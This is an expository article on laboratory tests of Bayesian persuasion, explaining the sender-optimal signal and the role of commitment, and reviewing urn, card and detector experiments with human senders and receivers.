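# Laboratory experiments on Bayesian persuasion with known sender preferences

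## The persuasion game and the signal that is best for the sender

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one person can change another's decision by choosing what information she will receive. The persuader, or sender, cannot pay or threaten the decision maker, or receiver, and he cannot falsify the information once it exists. He chooses how to produce it, such as which test to run, which witnesses to question, or how many grades to put on a grading scale. The receiver sees his choice, understands why he made it, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) set out the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* and proved that the sender can still often gain.

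Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" opens with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with an investigation that always uncovers the truth she convicts 30 per cent. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. When the judge sees incriminating results, she infers that the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor wants convictions.

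*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a survey of the field, lists persuasion alongside changing people's incentives and making an action easier to take as ways of influencing them. Economists have applied the persuasion model to school grades, stress tests of banks and police patrols. Since about 2017 they have also tested it in the laboratory, where volunteers play sender and receiver for money. An experimenter who sets the payoffs can calculate in advance exactly which information a sender should provide, and then observe what people do.

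### The game

Most of the experiments use a version of the game with two states and two actions. The state is either high or low, and both players start with the same prior probability, m, that it is high. The receiver chooses a high or a low action and wants it to match the state. The sender earns a payoff only when the receiver chooses the high action, whatever the state.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) describes the receiver's payoffs with a single number, q. She loses q if she takes the high action in the low state, 1 − q if she takes the low action in the high state, and nothing if her action matches the state. If she believes that the state is high with probability p, her expected loss is q(1 − p) from the high action and (1 − q)p from the low action. The high action is therefore at least as good exactly when p ≥ q, so q is the persuasion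 threshold, the belief at which she switches to the action the sender wants. When both mistakes carry the same loss, q is 1/2. If the prior m were at least q, the receiver would take the high action without further information and the sender would do best to reveal nothing, so the interesting case is m < q.

The sender chooses a signal, which is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. In Kamenica's description of the game, the receiver sees which signal the sender chose, and then the state is drawn at random. A message is drawn next, with the probabilities that the signal gives for that state. The receiver sees the message and acts.

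Suppose there are two messages, one recommending each action. Let x be the probability of the high message in the high state and y its probability in the low state. By Bayes' rule, a receiver who sees the high message holds the posterior

mx / (mx + (1 − m)y).

The numerator is the chance that the state is high and the high message appears. The denominator is the chance that the high message appears at all.

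The posteriors, weighted by the probability of each message, must average to the prior. The posterior after the high message times the probability of that message is mx. The same product for the low message is m(1 − x), and the two add up to m. So if one message raises the receiver's belief, the other must lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse, that some signal produces any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, so Bayes' rule places no other constraint on the sender.

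### The sender's best signal

The sender needs at most two messages. If two messages both led the receiver to take the high action, the sender could merge them. The posterior after the merged message would lie between the two original posteriors, so it would still be at or above q, and the receiver would still take the high action.

Let V be the probability that the receiver takes the high action. Her posterior is at least q when she takes it and at least zero otherwise, so her average posterior is at least qV. Since that average must equal m, V cannot exceed m/q.

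To reach this ceiling, the sender has to make both bounds tight. The posterior after the low message must be exactly zero, so the low message must never appear in the high state, and x = 1. The posterior after the high message must be exactly q. Putting x = 1 into Bayes' rule and solving for y gives

y = m(1 − q) / (q(1 − m)).

The sender-optimal signal always recommends the high action in the high state, recommends it in the low state with probability y, and succeeds with probability m/q. With the prosecutor's numbers, m = 0.3 and q = 0.5, y is three in seven and the probability of success is 60 per cent.

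Kamenica and Gentzkow explain the two conditions by showing how a prosecutor could do better if either failed. If his investigation sometimes cleared guilty defendants, he could make it do so less often. He would get more incriminating results, and the judge would trust each of them more. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after an incriminating result, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent defendants and she would still convict. He can keep doing this until she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

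A higher prior helps the sender, since both y and m/q rise with m. A higher threshold hurts him because he must recommend the high action less often in the low state, and the receiver learns more as a result. These results assume that the sender can choose any signal. Ball and Espin-Sanchez (2021), in *Experimental Persuasion*, study the more general problem of a sender limited to a feasible set of experiments. Bayesian persuasion is the special case in which every experiment is feasible. Laboratory senders often choose from a short list, so their optimal signal is the best one on that list.

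### One red ball and two blue

Fréchette and colleagues turned the game into a guessing task with an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The computer draws one ball, and the receiver earns $2 if she guesses its colour correctly. The sender earns $2 if she guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. Red is the high state, so m = 1/3, and because a correct guess pays the same for either colour, q = 1/2. The formula gives y = 1/2, so the sender should always send the red message when the ball is red and send it half the time when the ball is blue.

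The table compares this signal with two simpler ones. All three send the red message whenever the ball is red but differ in how often they send it when the ball is blue.

| Signal | Red message when the ball is blue | Posterior on red after a red message | Sender's expected payoff | Receiver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | always | 1/3 | $0 | $1.33 |
| Full information | never | 1 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
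| Sender-optimal | half the time | 1/2 | $1.33 | $1.33 |

In six typical rounds, the ball is red twice and blue four times. Under the sender-optimal signal, the red message appears in both red rounds and in two of the blue ones. A receiver who follows the signal therefore guesses red in four of the six rounds, which earns the sender an average of about $1.33 per round. She guesses correctly in the two red rounds and in the two blue rounds with a blue message, but she would also be right four times out of six if she had no information and always guessed blue.

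The tie arises because the receiver's posterior after a red message is exactly 1/2, so either guess earns her $1 on average. She could ignore the message and guess blue, as she would have done uninformed, without lowering her expected payoff. The same holds for any m and q, because the sender-optimal signal always leaves her exactly at the threshold after a red message. Both full information and the sender-optimal signal raise the sum of the two players' payoffs from $1.33 to $2.67, but the sender-optimal signal gives the whole gain to the sender.

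Much then depends on what the receiver does when she is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she chooses the action the sender prefers. One defence of this assumption is that the sender can always make her strictly prefer that action by giving up very little. If he sends the red message for 49 per cent of blue balls instead of 50, the posterior probability of red rises to about 0.505, she strictly prefers red, and he still expects $1.32. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, dropped the assumption and asked when the sender's equilibrium payoff is still unique and equal to the standard one. In games with finitely many states and actions, it is enough that every action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is the only optimal one at some other belief. Almost all such games, including the urn game, meet this condition.

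In the laboratory, a sender may have no way to break the receiver's indifference by conceding one percentage point. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, had senders sort two red and three blue cards into red and blue envelopes, and the computer then drew one envelope. With m = 2/5 and q = 1/2, the textbook optimum puts both red cards and two blue cards into red envelopes. A red envelope is then drawn 80 per cent of the time and leaves the receiver indifferent. The next most ambitious choice puts only one blue card in a red envelope. Red envelopes then come up 60 per cent of the time, but two in three of them hold a red card. If an indifferent receiver guesses red with a probability below 0.75, this choice earns the sender more, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

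The receiver also has less at stake than the sender at the optimum. In the urn game, a receiver who guesses blue after a red message with posterior 1/2 loses nothing on average, while the sender loses $2. At a posterior of 0.6, the same guess would cost the receiver 40 cents on average. The model's prediction for receivers is therefore least secure at the signal it predicts senders will choose, and some guesses of blue there do not by themselves show that anyone made an error.

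### Commitment

The sender's advantage depends on commitment, meaning that he cannot change the signal after he learns the state. When the ball is blue, his announced signal sends the blue message half the time, but once he sees the ball he would prefer to send red for certain. If he could switch in private, the receiver would expect him to, so she would learn nothing from a red message and would always guess blue. He would then earn $0. Economists call this situation, in which the sender cannot commit, cheap talk.

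Without commitment, the outcome is different when information is verifiable, meaning that the sender can withhold the truth but not state a falsehood. A sender with a red ball then shows it, and the receiver takes silence to mean blue. The receiver therefore always learns the color, and the sender earns the $0.67 of full information. With commitment, the sender earns $1.33 under either rule. When information is verifiable, he can do this by staying silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, so that silence has the same effect as the red message under the other rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other communication game with the same preferences gives the sender more than he gets with commitment.

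Kamenica and Gentzkow give two examples of such commitment in practice. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the United States Supreme Court obliged prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register the design of a drug trial before they enrol a patient. Kamenica adds the example of a school that publishes its grading policy. The school may know every student's ability, as long as employers know how it turns ability into grades. Other theorists have dropped the assumption that the sender can commit. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs several experiments, looks at the results, and discloses whichever of them he likes.

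In the laboratory, software enforces the sender's commitment. The sender enters his signal, and the program shows it to the receiver and draws the message from it. The experimenter can also weaken this commitment. Fréchette and colleagues draw the message from the announced signal only with a set probability. Otherwise, the message comes from a revision that the sender makes in private after seeing the ball. The probability measures the strength of commitment.

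### What "known preferences" means

Nguyen lists three obstacles to testing the model outside the laboratory: a researcher cannot observe how much private information people hold, cannot observe which signals a persuader had available, and can hardly elicit anyone's preferences. The last is the most serious, because a researcher who infers the sender's preferences from his behaviour, and then tests whether the behaviour suits those preferences, risks circular reasoning. Mensch (2026), whose *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* develops a test that does not require known preferences, notes that any signal is optimal for a sender who is indifferent among all actions.

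With known preferences, the experimenter sets both players' payoffs and tells both players what they are. In their *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) reproduce instructions that they read aloud to the whole room. The instructions state that the receiver earns $2 for guessing the right colour and that the sender earns $2 only if the receiver guesses red. The number of balls of each colour determines m and the receiver's payoffs determine q, so the sender's best signal can be calculated before anyone makes a choice.

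Experimenters can also change the optimal signal and test whether behaviour changes with it. In one variant, Fréchette and colleagues kept the same urn but paid the receiver $2 for a correct guess of blue and only 67 cents for a correct guess of red. She should now guess red only if its probability is at least 3/4. The sender should therefore send the red message for one blue ball in six instead of one in two, and his chance of success falls from 2/3 to 4/9. To keep his expected payoff at $1.33, they raised his prize from $2 to $3.

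Paying each player either one prize or nothing also means that the experimenter need not know the players' attitudes to risk, because anyone who faces only two outcomes wants the better one to be as likely as possible. This does not hold for the receiver in the variant with unequal prizes. A risk-averse receiver would value 67 cents at more than a third of what she values $2, so her true threshold would be somewhat below 3/4.

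The sender's preferences are known only where money is concerned. Whatever the payoffs, participants may also dislike deceiving people or resent a sender who keeps everything for himself. A sender who does not choose the signal computed to be optimal may have miscalculated, or he may have cared about something that the experimenter did not pay for.

### The usual laboratory rules

In most of the experiments, each participant becomes a sender or a receiver at the start and keeps that role throughout. Fréchette and colleagues had everyone play two unpaid practice rounds from both sides, then fixed the roles because they thought the tasks were hard enough to require experience.

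After each round, the program randomly pairs senders and receivers again, because the model describes a single encounter. Pairs who stayed together could behave in ways the model leaves out, such as a receiver punishing a sender until he reveals more. Fréchette and colleagues cite experiments on duopoly (markets with two sellers) in which fixed pairs colluded and randomly matched pairs did not. In the experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), play was anonymous, and participants knew they were unlikely to meet the same person in two consecutive rounds.

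Participants are paid for every round, usually in small amounts. Fréchette and colleagues ran 25 paid rounds and Wu and Ye ran 30. Nguyen ran 80 in her main sessions, at 25 cents a success. In the urn game, a sender who chooses full information over the optimal signal gives up 67 cents a round, or nearly $17 over 25 rounds, if receivers behave as the model assumes.

Some experimenters use the strategy method, in which the receiver states a choice for every possible message before she learns which one was drawn. Fréchette and colleagues did this, whereas in Wu and Ye's experiment the receiver saw one message and made one guess. The strategy method yields several choices per round, including her responses to messages that were not drawn, but she has to decide about messages she has not actually received.

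The receivers are usually people. Fréchette and colleagues considered using a computer that follows Bayes' rule instead, but decided against it, partly because a sender's beliefs about how others will read his messages are central to the problem, and partly because such a computer is hard to explain to participants. With human receivers, a sender's signal can be compared with either the signal that is optimal against a Bayesian receiver or the signal that would have earned him the most from the receivers he actually met.

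### Measuring how much a signal reveals

A sender who chooses freely can miss the optimum in many directions, so experimenters need a single figure for how informative his signal was. Fréchette and colleagues use the correlation between the state and the receiver's action. Let α be the probability that she takes the high action in the high state, β the probability that she takes it in the low state, and V = mα + (1 − m)β its overall probability. The correlation is

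φ = (α − β) √(m(1 − m)) / √(V(1 − V)).

The correlation between the receiver's action and the state is 1 when her action always matches the state and 0 when the two are unrelated. At the sender-optimal signal it equals √((q − m)/(1 − m)), where m is the prior probability of the state in which she prefers the action the sender wants, and q is the lowest probability of that state at which she takes it. The correlation is 1/2 in the urn game and about 0.79 when the threshold q is 3/4 and the prior is the same.

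They compute the correlation in two ways. The Bayesian correlation, φB, measures the information sent, using the sender's actual signal and the action a perfect Bayesian would take after each message. Plain φ measures the information received, using the receiver's actual choices. Suppose a sender picks the optimal signal in the urn game, and receivers guess red after only 80 per cent of red messages and after no blue ones. Then φB is 0.50 and φ is 0.38, and the gap comes entirely from the receivers' choices.

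φB has a cliff in it. A sender who sends the red message for 51 per cent of blue balls leaves the receiver with a posterior just below 1/2. A Bayesian would guess blue after either message, and φB drops from 0.50 to zero, although the signal has hardly changed. An average φB across senders therefore mixes people who revealed little with people who overreached by a hair. To guard against this, Fréchette and colleagues also report the posterior divergence, the average posterior in the high state minus the average posterior in the low state. It ignores the receiver's payoffs altogether. In the urn game it is 0.25 at the optimum and 0.24 for the sender who overreaches.

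Wu and Ye instead measure the probability that a receiver who uses the information well will guess correctly. In the urn game that probability is 1 under full information and 2/3 under both the sender-optimal signal and no information. The correlation puts the sender-optimal signal halfway between no information and full information, so the informativeness figures of the two experiments are not comparable.

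## Senders who choose from a short menu of signals

In one of the first laboratory tests of the persuasion model, Nguyen gave each sender five cards to sort, which allowed only a few possible signals. Wu and Ye later gave their senders three cards. With so few options, an experimenter can calculate the payoff from each, count how often senders choose the best one, and compare that share with what random choice would produce. A short menu also prevents senders from missing the optimum by one percentage point and ending up on the wrong side of the sharp drop in φB. The drawback is that the experimenter learns which listed option a sender prefers, but not what signal the sender would have designed.

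### Six ways to sort five cards

Nguyen recruited 144 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, none of whom had played a persuasion game before. The sender sorted two red and three blue cards into coloured envelopes, and the computer drew one envelope. The receiver saw how the sender had sorted the cards and the colour of the drawn envelope, then guessed the colour of the card inside. She earned one unit of experimental money for a correct guess, and the sender earned one unit whenever she guessed red.

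In this design, the card's colour is the state, the envelope's colour is the message, and the way cards are sorted into envelopes is the signal. Subjects can count cards instead of applying Bayes' rule. A receiver who sees a red envelope, and knows that the red envelopes hold two red cards and one blue, can tell that the card is twice as likely to be red as blue. The sender can make the same count before choosing a signal to see how convincing each envelope will be.

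The sender can put none, one or both of the red cards and up to three of the blue cards into red envelopes, which makes twelve possible signals. Swapping the two envelope colours doesn't change what the receiver can learn, because she has seen the sorting, so the twelve signals reduce to six strategies. The table shows how often each strategy leads her to guess red if she always guesses the likelier colour and guesses red with probability p at a tie.

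| How the sender groups the cards | Chance of a guess of red | The same chance if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 0 | 0 |
| One red alone; one red with three blue | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| One red with one blue; one red with two blue | 0.4p | 0.24 |
| Two red; three blue (full information) | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Two red with two blue; one blue alone | 0.8p | 0.48 |
| Two red with one blue; two blue | 0.6 | 0.60 |

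As the first section showed, the textbook optimum, with two blue cards beside the red ones, beats the strategy with a single blue card only if p, the share of red guesses at a tie, exceeds 0.75. Nguyen assumed that p would not exceed 0.75, and defined the single-blue-card strategy as optimal. Her receivers' guesses supported this assumption. In *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion”*, a commentary on her experiment, Lu (2017) put p at about 60 per cent. At that rate the textbook optimum succeeds 48 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the single-blue-card strategy.

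Receivers also sometimes guess the less likely colour, so the modest strategy is a little less safe than the table suggests. Suppose they guess red only nine times in ten when two of the three cards in the group are red. The modest strategy then succeeds 54 per cent of the time. The textbook optimum does better only if p is above 0.675, so a p of 0.6 is still too low.

Avoiding the tie lowers the sender's chance of winning so much because the deck is so small. With five cards, the smallest step away from the tie takes him from 80 per cent to 60. With 20 red cards and 30 blue ones, he could group all the red cards with 19 blue ones, and red would still be the likelier colour in that group. He would then win 78 per cent of the time if receivers reliably guessed the likelier colour at such close odds.

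The strategy that Nguyen counts as optimal is therefore more informative than the theory's sender-optimal signal. Its Bayesian correlation between state and action is 0.67, against 0.41 for the theory's signal. A sender who chooses it shows that he can mix truth and falsehood to his advantage, but not that he would push the receiver all the way to her threshold. Doing that would have been unwise, because receivers split 60 to 40 when indifferent.

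### Learning over eighty rounds

Nguyen began with a pilot of nine sessions, each with six to eight people. Participants played four practice rounds and 16 paid ones, earning 80 cents per success, and senders could choose from all six strategies. Receivers behaved much as the model predicts, but senders did not converge on the strategy that paid best. She found their choices consistent with random selection, although she also saw deliberate attempts to influence receivers' beliefs. Random choice and deliberate influence are hard to tell apart here because five of the six strategies change the receiver's beliefs, so a sender choosing at random would usually pick one of them.

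Lu reports that senders in the pilot chose in line with the theory only about a third of the time and hardly improved. Random choice would produce any given strategy one time in six. A third is therefore somewhat better than chance if only one strategy counts as in line with the theory, but equal to chance if both the textbook optimum and the modest strategy count.

For the main experiment, Nguyen cut the menu to four strategies and extended play to 80 paid rounds at 25 cents per success, again following four practice rounds. The program also showed senders the average payoff each strategy had earned in previous rounds. Eighty-four people took part in seven sessions. Lu reports that senders chose the optimal strategy about a third of the time at first and nearly two thirds of the time in rounds 60 to 80. Nguyen reports a share of about 70 per cent by the end of the last round, and found that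 senders chose the optimal strategy significantly more often than any other.

Individual senders differed more than these averages suggest. According to Lu, about half settled on the optimal strategy, a quarter settled on another one, and a quarter never settled. If half of the 84 participants were senders, roughly 21 people learned the best choice, ten learned a worse one and ten kept switching. The switchers cannot have been choosing at random, because for the total to come near two thirds, they must have picked the optimal strategy in about six rounds out of ten, when chance would give one in four. Nguyen concluded that the theory predicts the aggregate behaviour of experienced participants, and that some individuals depart from it systematically.

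It is harder to say why senders did better in the main experiment than in the pilot, because Nguyen changed several things at once. In the main experiment, senders had fewer strategies to consider, five times as many paid rounds, and a running score for each strategy, while each success was worth less than a third as much. A long session with feedback and all six strategies would isolate the effect of the shorter menu. Nguyen lists a six-strategy treatment among her robustness checks, but her 2017 presentation gives no figures for it.

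Some senders may also have had too little reason to search for a better signal. A sender who always chose full information gave up 20 percentage points in his success rate, worth five cents a round or $4 over the whole session. A sender who was content with his earnings or preferred to be honest could have kept choosing it at little cost.

### Three detectors

Wu and Ye also ran their experiment at the University of Arizona, with 92 students in the single-sender part. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and the computer drew one. The sender chose one of three devices, called detectors, to report its colour. The Full detector always reported the true colour, and the None detector sent no message. The Partial detector always reported a red ball as red but also reported a blue ball as red 20 per cent of the time. The receiver saw which detector the sender chose and what it reported,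 then guessed the ball's colour.

The sender earned 100 units if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned 50 for a correct guess, with 100 units worth a dollar. Wu and Ye chose these amounts so that the two players would earn about the same in equilibrium. They limited senders to three detectors because they expected participants to have difficulty understanding the full problem in the time available.

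The prior is 30 per cent, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, and the persuasion threshold is again one half. The sender-optimal signal from the first section therefore still applies, and the last row of the table shows what the sender would have earned by using it.

| Signal | Blue balls reported as red | Red messages | Red messages that are true | Sender's expected payoff | Receiver's expected payoff |
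|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no message | none | n/a | 0 | 35 |
| Full | 0% | 30% | 100% | 30 | 50 |
| Partial | 20% | 44% | 68% | 44 | 43 |
| Best signal with a free choice | 43% | 60% | 50% | 60 | 35 |

Partial is the best detector on the list, and senders chose it 66 per cent of the time over the 30 paid rounds and 70 per cent of the time in the last ten. Full accounted for about 25 per cent of choices throughout. Senders chose None 9 per cent of the time overall and had almost stopped choosing it by the end. In the version of the study published in 2023, Wu and Ye describe these results as "strong support" for Kamenica and Gentzkow.

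Unlike Nguyen's senders, these senders needed little practice. They chose Partial more than 60 per cent of the time even in the first ten rounds. One likely reason is that their choice was easier. A sender who sees that sending no message gains him nothing has only two detectors left, and would pick Partial half the time by chance. Partial made up 73 per cent of the choices that gave the receiver any information, which is clearly more than half but less striking than its 66 per cent share of all choices among the three options.

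The design also removes the tie, because a receiver who guesses blue after a red message from Partial is right only 32 per cent of the time instead of 68, and so loses 18 cents on average. Wu and Ye's receivers guessed red after about 86 per cent of these messages, and they nearly always followed messages that revealed the colour for certain. Against receivers who behaved this way, Partial earned a sender about 39 units a round and Full about 30. The detector that was best in theory was therefore also best in practice, but its advantage was about nine cents a round instead of the predicted 14.

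Senders earned $10.40 on average over the session. They would have earned $13.20 if they had always chosen Partial and receivers had always followed the messages, and a little under $12 if they had always chosen Partial but met the same receivers. The shortfall therefore comes partly from the senders' choices and partly from the receivers' guesses.

Wu and Ye repeated their analysis without the senders who had chosen None more than twice in the last ten rounds, because these people may not have understood the setup. Among the rest, the share of Partial in those rounds rose from 70 to 76 per cent. This increase is not very informative, since dropping people who chose the worst option is bound to raise the share of the others. The share of Full is more informative. It was still 22 per cent, so most of the remaining departures from the optimum were choices to reveal everything, which are harder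 to explain by confusion about the task.

### What a sender could not choose

If Wu and Ye's senders had been free to choose the share y of blue balls reported as red, they would have expected to earn 30 + 70y units from a Bayesian receiver for y up to 3/7. Above that, a red message would no longer have convinced her, and they would have earned nothing. The Partial signal fixes y at 0.2, which raises expected earnings by 14 units over full information, less than half of the 30 units that the sender-optimal signal would add.

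The experiment could therefore test whether senders prefer some distortion to the whole truth, but not how much distortion they want. Senders who would have reported 10 per cent or 43 per cent of blue balls as red both had to settle for Partial. A sender who would have chosen 60 per cent would have lost every round against a Bayesian receiver, who would not believe someone who lied that often. With the menu, he could choose Partial instead and count as a success for the theory.

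Partial is also the middle option. A sender who works out the receiver's beliefs will choose it, but so will one who feels that full disclosure gives away too much and silence looks evasive. Offering two partial detectors, one at 20 per cent and one at 40, would help to distinguish these senders. The more aggressive detector would send a red message 58 per cent of the time, and 52 per cent of those messages would be true. Only a sender who had compared how credible the two detectors' red messages are would have good reason to expect either message to work.

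Menus can also hide senders who do not use commitment. A sender who acts as if he could still change the message after seeing the ball would want to report red every time. In Nguyen's game he can do this by putting every card into a red envelope, so the error is visible. Wu and Ye's list has no detector that always reports red, so he has to choose something else. Fréchette and colleagues let senders write their own probabilities and found a group who behaved this way.

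A restricted menu still allows a legitimate test of the theory for the options on it, and Partial is the best of the three detectors. But the results can't be used to compare how much information senders reveal with how much they would reveal at the unrestricted optimum. In Wu and Ye's game, the best signal has a Bayesian correlation of 0.53 when senders can choose freely and 0.74 when they choose from the menu. Even if all the senders had played perfectly, receivers would have learned much more than they do under Kamenica and Gentzkow's optimum, because nothing less informative on the menu worked.

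### Feedback and understanding

A sender choosing from a short list of strategies can find the best one without understanding why it is best. In Nguyen's main experiment, a sender could try each of the four strategies a few times, compare the averages shown on screen, and keep using the strategy with the highest, without knowing anything about the receiver's beliefs.

Lu asked why Nguyen had not just told senders after each round whether the receiver had guessed red or blue. Senders would then have had to keep their own records and draw their own conclusions. Wu and Ye came closer to this design. After each round, their participants saw the ball's colour, the detector, the message, the guess and the payoffs, and an on-screen table listed their own earlier rounds. The table gave no averages, but a patient sender could have calculated them.

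Averages from a few rounds can mislead senders. Lu wondered whether the senders who settled on a worse strategy had tried the optimal one and been unlucky. Suppose a sender uses the averages from his own rounds to compare the optimal strategy, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, with one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, as full information does. After five tries of each, there is a 17 per cent chance that the worse strategy has the higher average and a 20 per cent chance that the two are level. After 20 tries of each, the chance that the worse one is ahead is still about 7 per cent. A sender who abandons the better strategy early also gets no further results from it that could change his mind.

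Lu thought bad luck could explain a preference for some of the strategies on the menu, but probably not for putting all the cards into red envelopes, since that hardly ever pays. He also asked about senders who had bad luck with the optimal strategy but chose it in the end anyway. They would be the experiment's best possible evidence of understanding, because the averages on the screen would have favored other strategies for a while. He asked whether the choices of senders who never settled on a strategy followed their past results.

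Experiments on other games give some reason to distinguish making good choices from understanding the game. *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback* (Rick and Weber, 2010) studied iterated dominance, which means solving a game by repeatedly ruling out moves that no sensible player would make. Across three experiments, people could learn this reasoning without feedback and then apply it to new games with a similar structure. People who had played the first games with feedback typically did not carry the lesson over. Asking players to explain their choices had much the same effect as withholding feedback, and Rick and Weber suggest that both make people think harder about the game.

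The economist Ginger Zhe Jin and her co-authors found a similar split between behaviour and beliefs in a game with verifiable information and no commitment. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silent senders, so some senders profited from silence. When participants learned after each round what the sender had withheld, behaviour slowly moved to the equilibrium, in which senders disclose everything. But receivers' stated beliefs about senders' strategies remained too trusting.

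Neither study involved a sender who commits to a signal, and the second is mainly about receivers. They do suggest a way to test whether senders understand the persuasion game. After 80 rounds with two red and three blue cards, a sender could receive a new deck for which a different sorting is best, with no averages on the screen. A sender who had only learned which button paid would have to start again. Nguyen's other robustness check, in which former receivers played as senders, is a partial test of understanding, since it tests whether experience of being persuaded helps someone to persuade.

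Lu suggested replacing the human receivers with automated ones as a further check. The human receivers mostly acted as the theory predicts, so senders should behave much the same towards a program. A large difference would mean that something else was influencing them, perhaps unease about misleading another person or fear that a receiver would punish an uninformative sender by guessing blue.

The experimenter would have to decide what the program guesses at a tie, when red and blue are equally likely, because in a game with five cards that choice determines the sender's best strategy. If the program always guesses red at a tie, the textbook optimum succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a sender who kept grouping his red cards with one blue card would be making a mistake. If it guesses red at 60 per cent of ties, the best strategy is the same as in the version with human receivers. Only then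 could the experimenter learn anything from a change in the senders' behaviour about how they regard the people they are trying to persuade.

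## Senders who design the signal freely, with full or partial commitment

In Fréchette and colleagues' urn game, with one red ball and two blue ones, senders set the probability of every message themselves instead of choosing from a menu. When lying was possible, they could choose how much to lie, and they could also make mistakes that the menus of Nguyen and of Wu and Ye ruled out. The experiment varied how firmly the announced signal bound senders and whether they could lie at all, both of which the menu experiments held fixed.

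### Three stages and two rules

In the first stage of each round, before anyone knew the colour of the ball, the sender announced a signal. He set it with two sliders, one for a red ball and one for a blue ball, moving pointers to divide each bar among the messages. A table above the bars showed the resulting probabilities as he moved the pointers. The pointers started in a new random place every time, so no signal served as a default.

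In the second stage the computer showed the sender the ball, and he could privately revise the part of the signal that applied to its colour. In the third stage the receiver, who had seen the announced signal but not the revision, chose a guess for every message she might get. The program then drew the message from either the announced signal or the revised one. The strength of commitment was the probability that it used the announced signal. This probability was 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and both players knew it. When it was 1, there was no second stage.

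The sender had three possible messages: "The Ball is Red", "The Ball is Blue", or no message. Under the unverifiable rule he could send any of them for either ball. Under the verifiable rule the software blocked false messages, so he could only tell the truth or stay silent.

The experiment combined two rules with three strengths of commitment, for six treatments. Fréchette and colleagues assigned each of 384 New York University undergraduates to a single treatment, giving each treatment about 32 senders and about 800 pairings over 25 paid rounds. After each round, a screen showed what had happened to both players. Sessions lasted about 100 minutes, and participants earned $36.55 on average, including a $10 show-up fee. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, to give participants time to learn the game, and the results are much the same with the last 15.

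### Why commitment should inform the receiver when the sender can lie

When the sender can lie, the revision is cheap talk. He sends the red message whatever the ball's colour, and the receiver learns nothing from it.

At a commitment of 0.2, four messages in five come from the revision. Even if the announced signal always matched the ball's colour, the red message would follow every red ball and 80 per cent of the blue ones. A receiver who saw it would put the probability of red at 38 per cent and guess blue. No announcement can persuade her to guess red, so the sender earns nothing.

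At a commitment level of 0.8, the sender can still expect the same $1.33 as under full commitment. He still wants to send the red message for half of the blue balls. The revision will do this for 20 per cent of them, so the announced signal has to supply the other 30 per cent, which it does if it assigns the red message to three blue balls in eight. He therefore announces a more truthful signal than he would under full commitment, to offset the revision. The receiver's posterior after a red message is exactly 1/2. This works whenever the revision alone sends the red message for no more than half of the blue balls, which requires a commitment level of at least 1/2. Below that level the Bayesian correlation φB should be zero, and above it φB should be 0.50.

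Commitment is worth $1.33 a round to the sender in the urn game because his best signal involves chance, so he has to treat identical blue balls differently. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, proved that in games with finitely many states and actions, apart from knife-edge cases, commitment has no value exactly when some optimal signal assigns a single message to each state with certainty. With two actions, commitment has no value for at least a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences.

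### Why it should hide information when he cannot

Under the verifiable rule, the revision reveals the ball's colour, as in the game without commitment, because the sender shows a red ball and silence therefore means blue. At a commitment of 0.2, the announced signal has little effect on this. Even if the sender announced silence for every red ball, silence would follow only 20 per cent of red balls and at least 80 per cent of blue ones, so the receiver would put the probability of red after silence at no more than one in nine. The sender therefore does best to show every red ball, and φB should be 1.

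With more commitment, the sender can profit from silence, but only by hiding good news. Showing a red ball gets him the same guess that silence would have, and it makes his silence less convincing. At full commitment, if he shows half of his red balls, he can stay silent about only a quarter of the blue ones instead of half, and his expected payoff falls from $1.33 to $1.00.

When commitment is 0.8, the revision undoes part of this. The sender should announce a plan to stay silent for every red ball and for one blue ball in four. After the revision, silence follows 80 per cent of red balls and 40 per cent of blue ones. Since there are twice as many blue balls, the receiver's posterior after silence is again 1/2. The sender's expected payoff is $1.20, and the predicted φB is 0.57. Such a scheme can work only if commitment is at least 2/3.

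Commitment should raise informativeness when lying is possible and lower it when lying is impossible. At full commitment, where the sender can stay silent instead of sending the red message, the two rules should give the same result. The experimenters therefore chose 0.8, which lies above both thresholds. They used 0.2 to represent no commitment because the theory predicts the same outcome at 0.2 and at zero, and other laboratories had already studied games with no commitment.

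These predictions rely on Fréchette and colleagues' assumption that an indifferent sender sends the red message when the ball is red. Without it, there can be an equilibrium with no communication even at a commitment of 0.6, which is above the threshold. Suppose that lying is possible. The sender could announce a perfectly honest signal and then, in the revision, send the blue message for every red ball and the red message for every blue one. The receiver would put the probability of red at 43 per cent after a red message and at 25 per cent after a blue one, so she would always guess blue. A sender who expects this has no reason to revise differently. Senders in the experiment mostly behaved as assumed. In the revision stage, the median probability of a red message for a red ball was 1.

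### What the senders revealed

The table gives the averages for all six treatments, measured by φB and by the posterior divergence.

| Rule | Commitment | Predicted φB | Observed φB | Predicted divergence | Observed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Unverifiable | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
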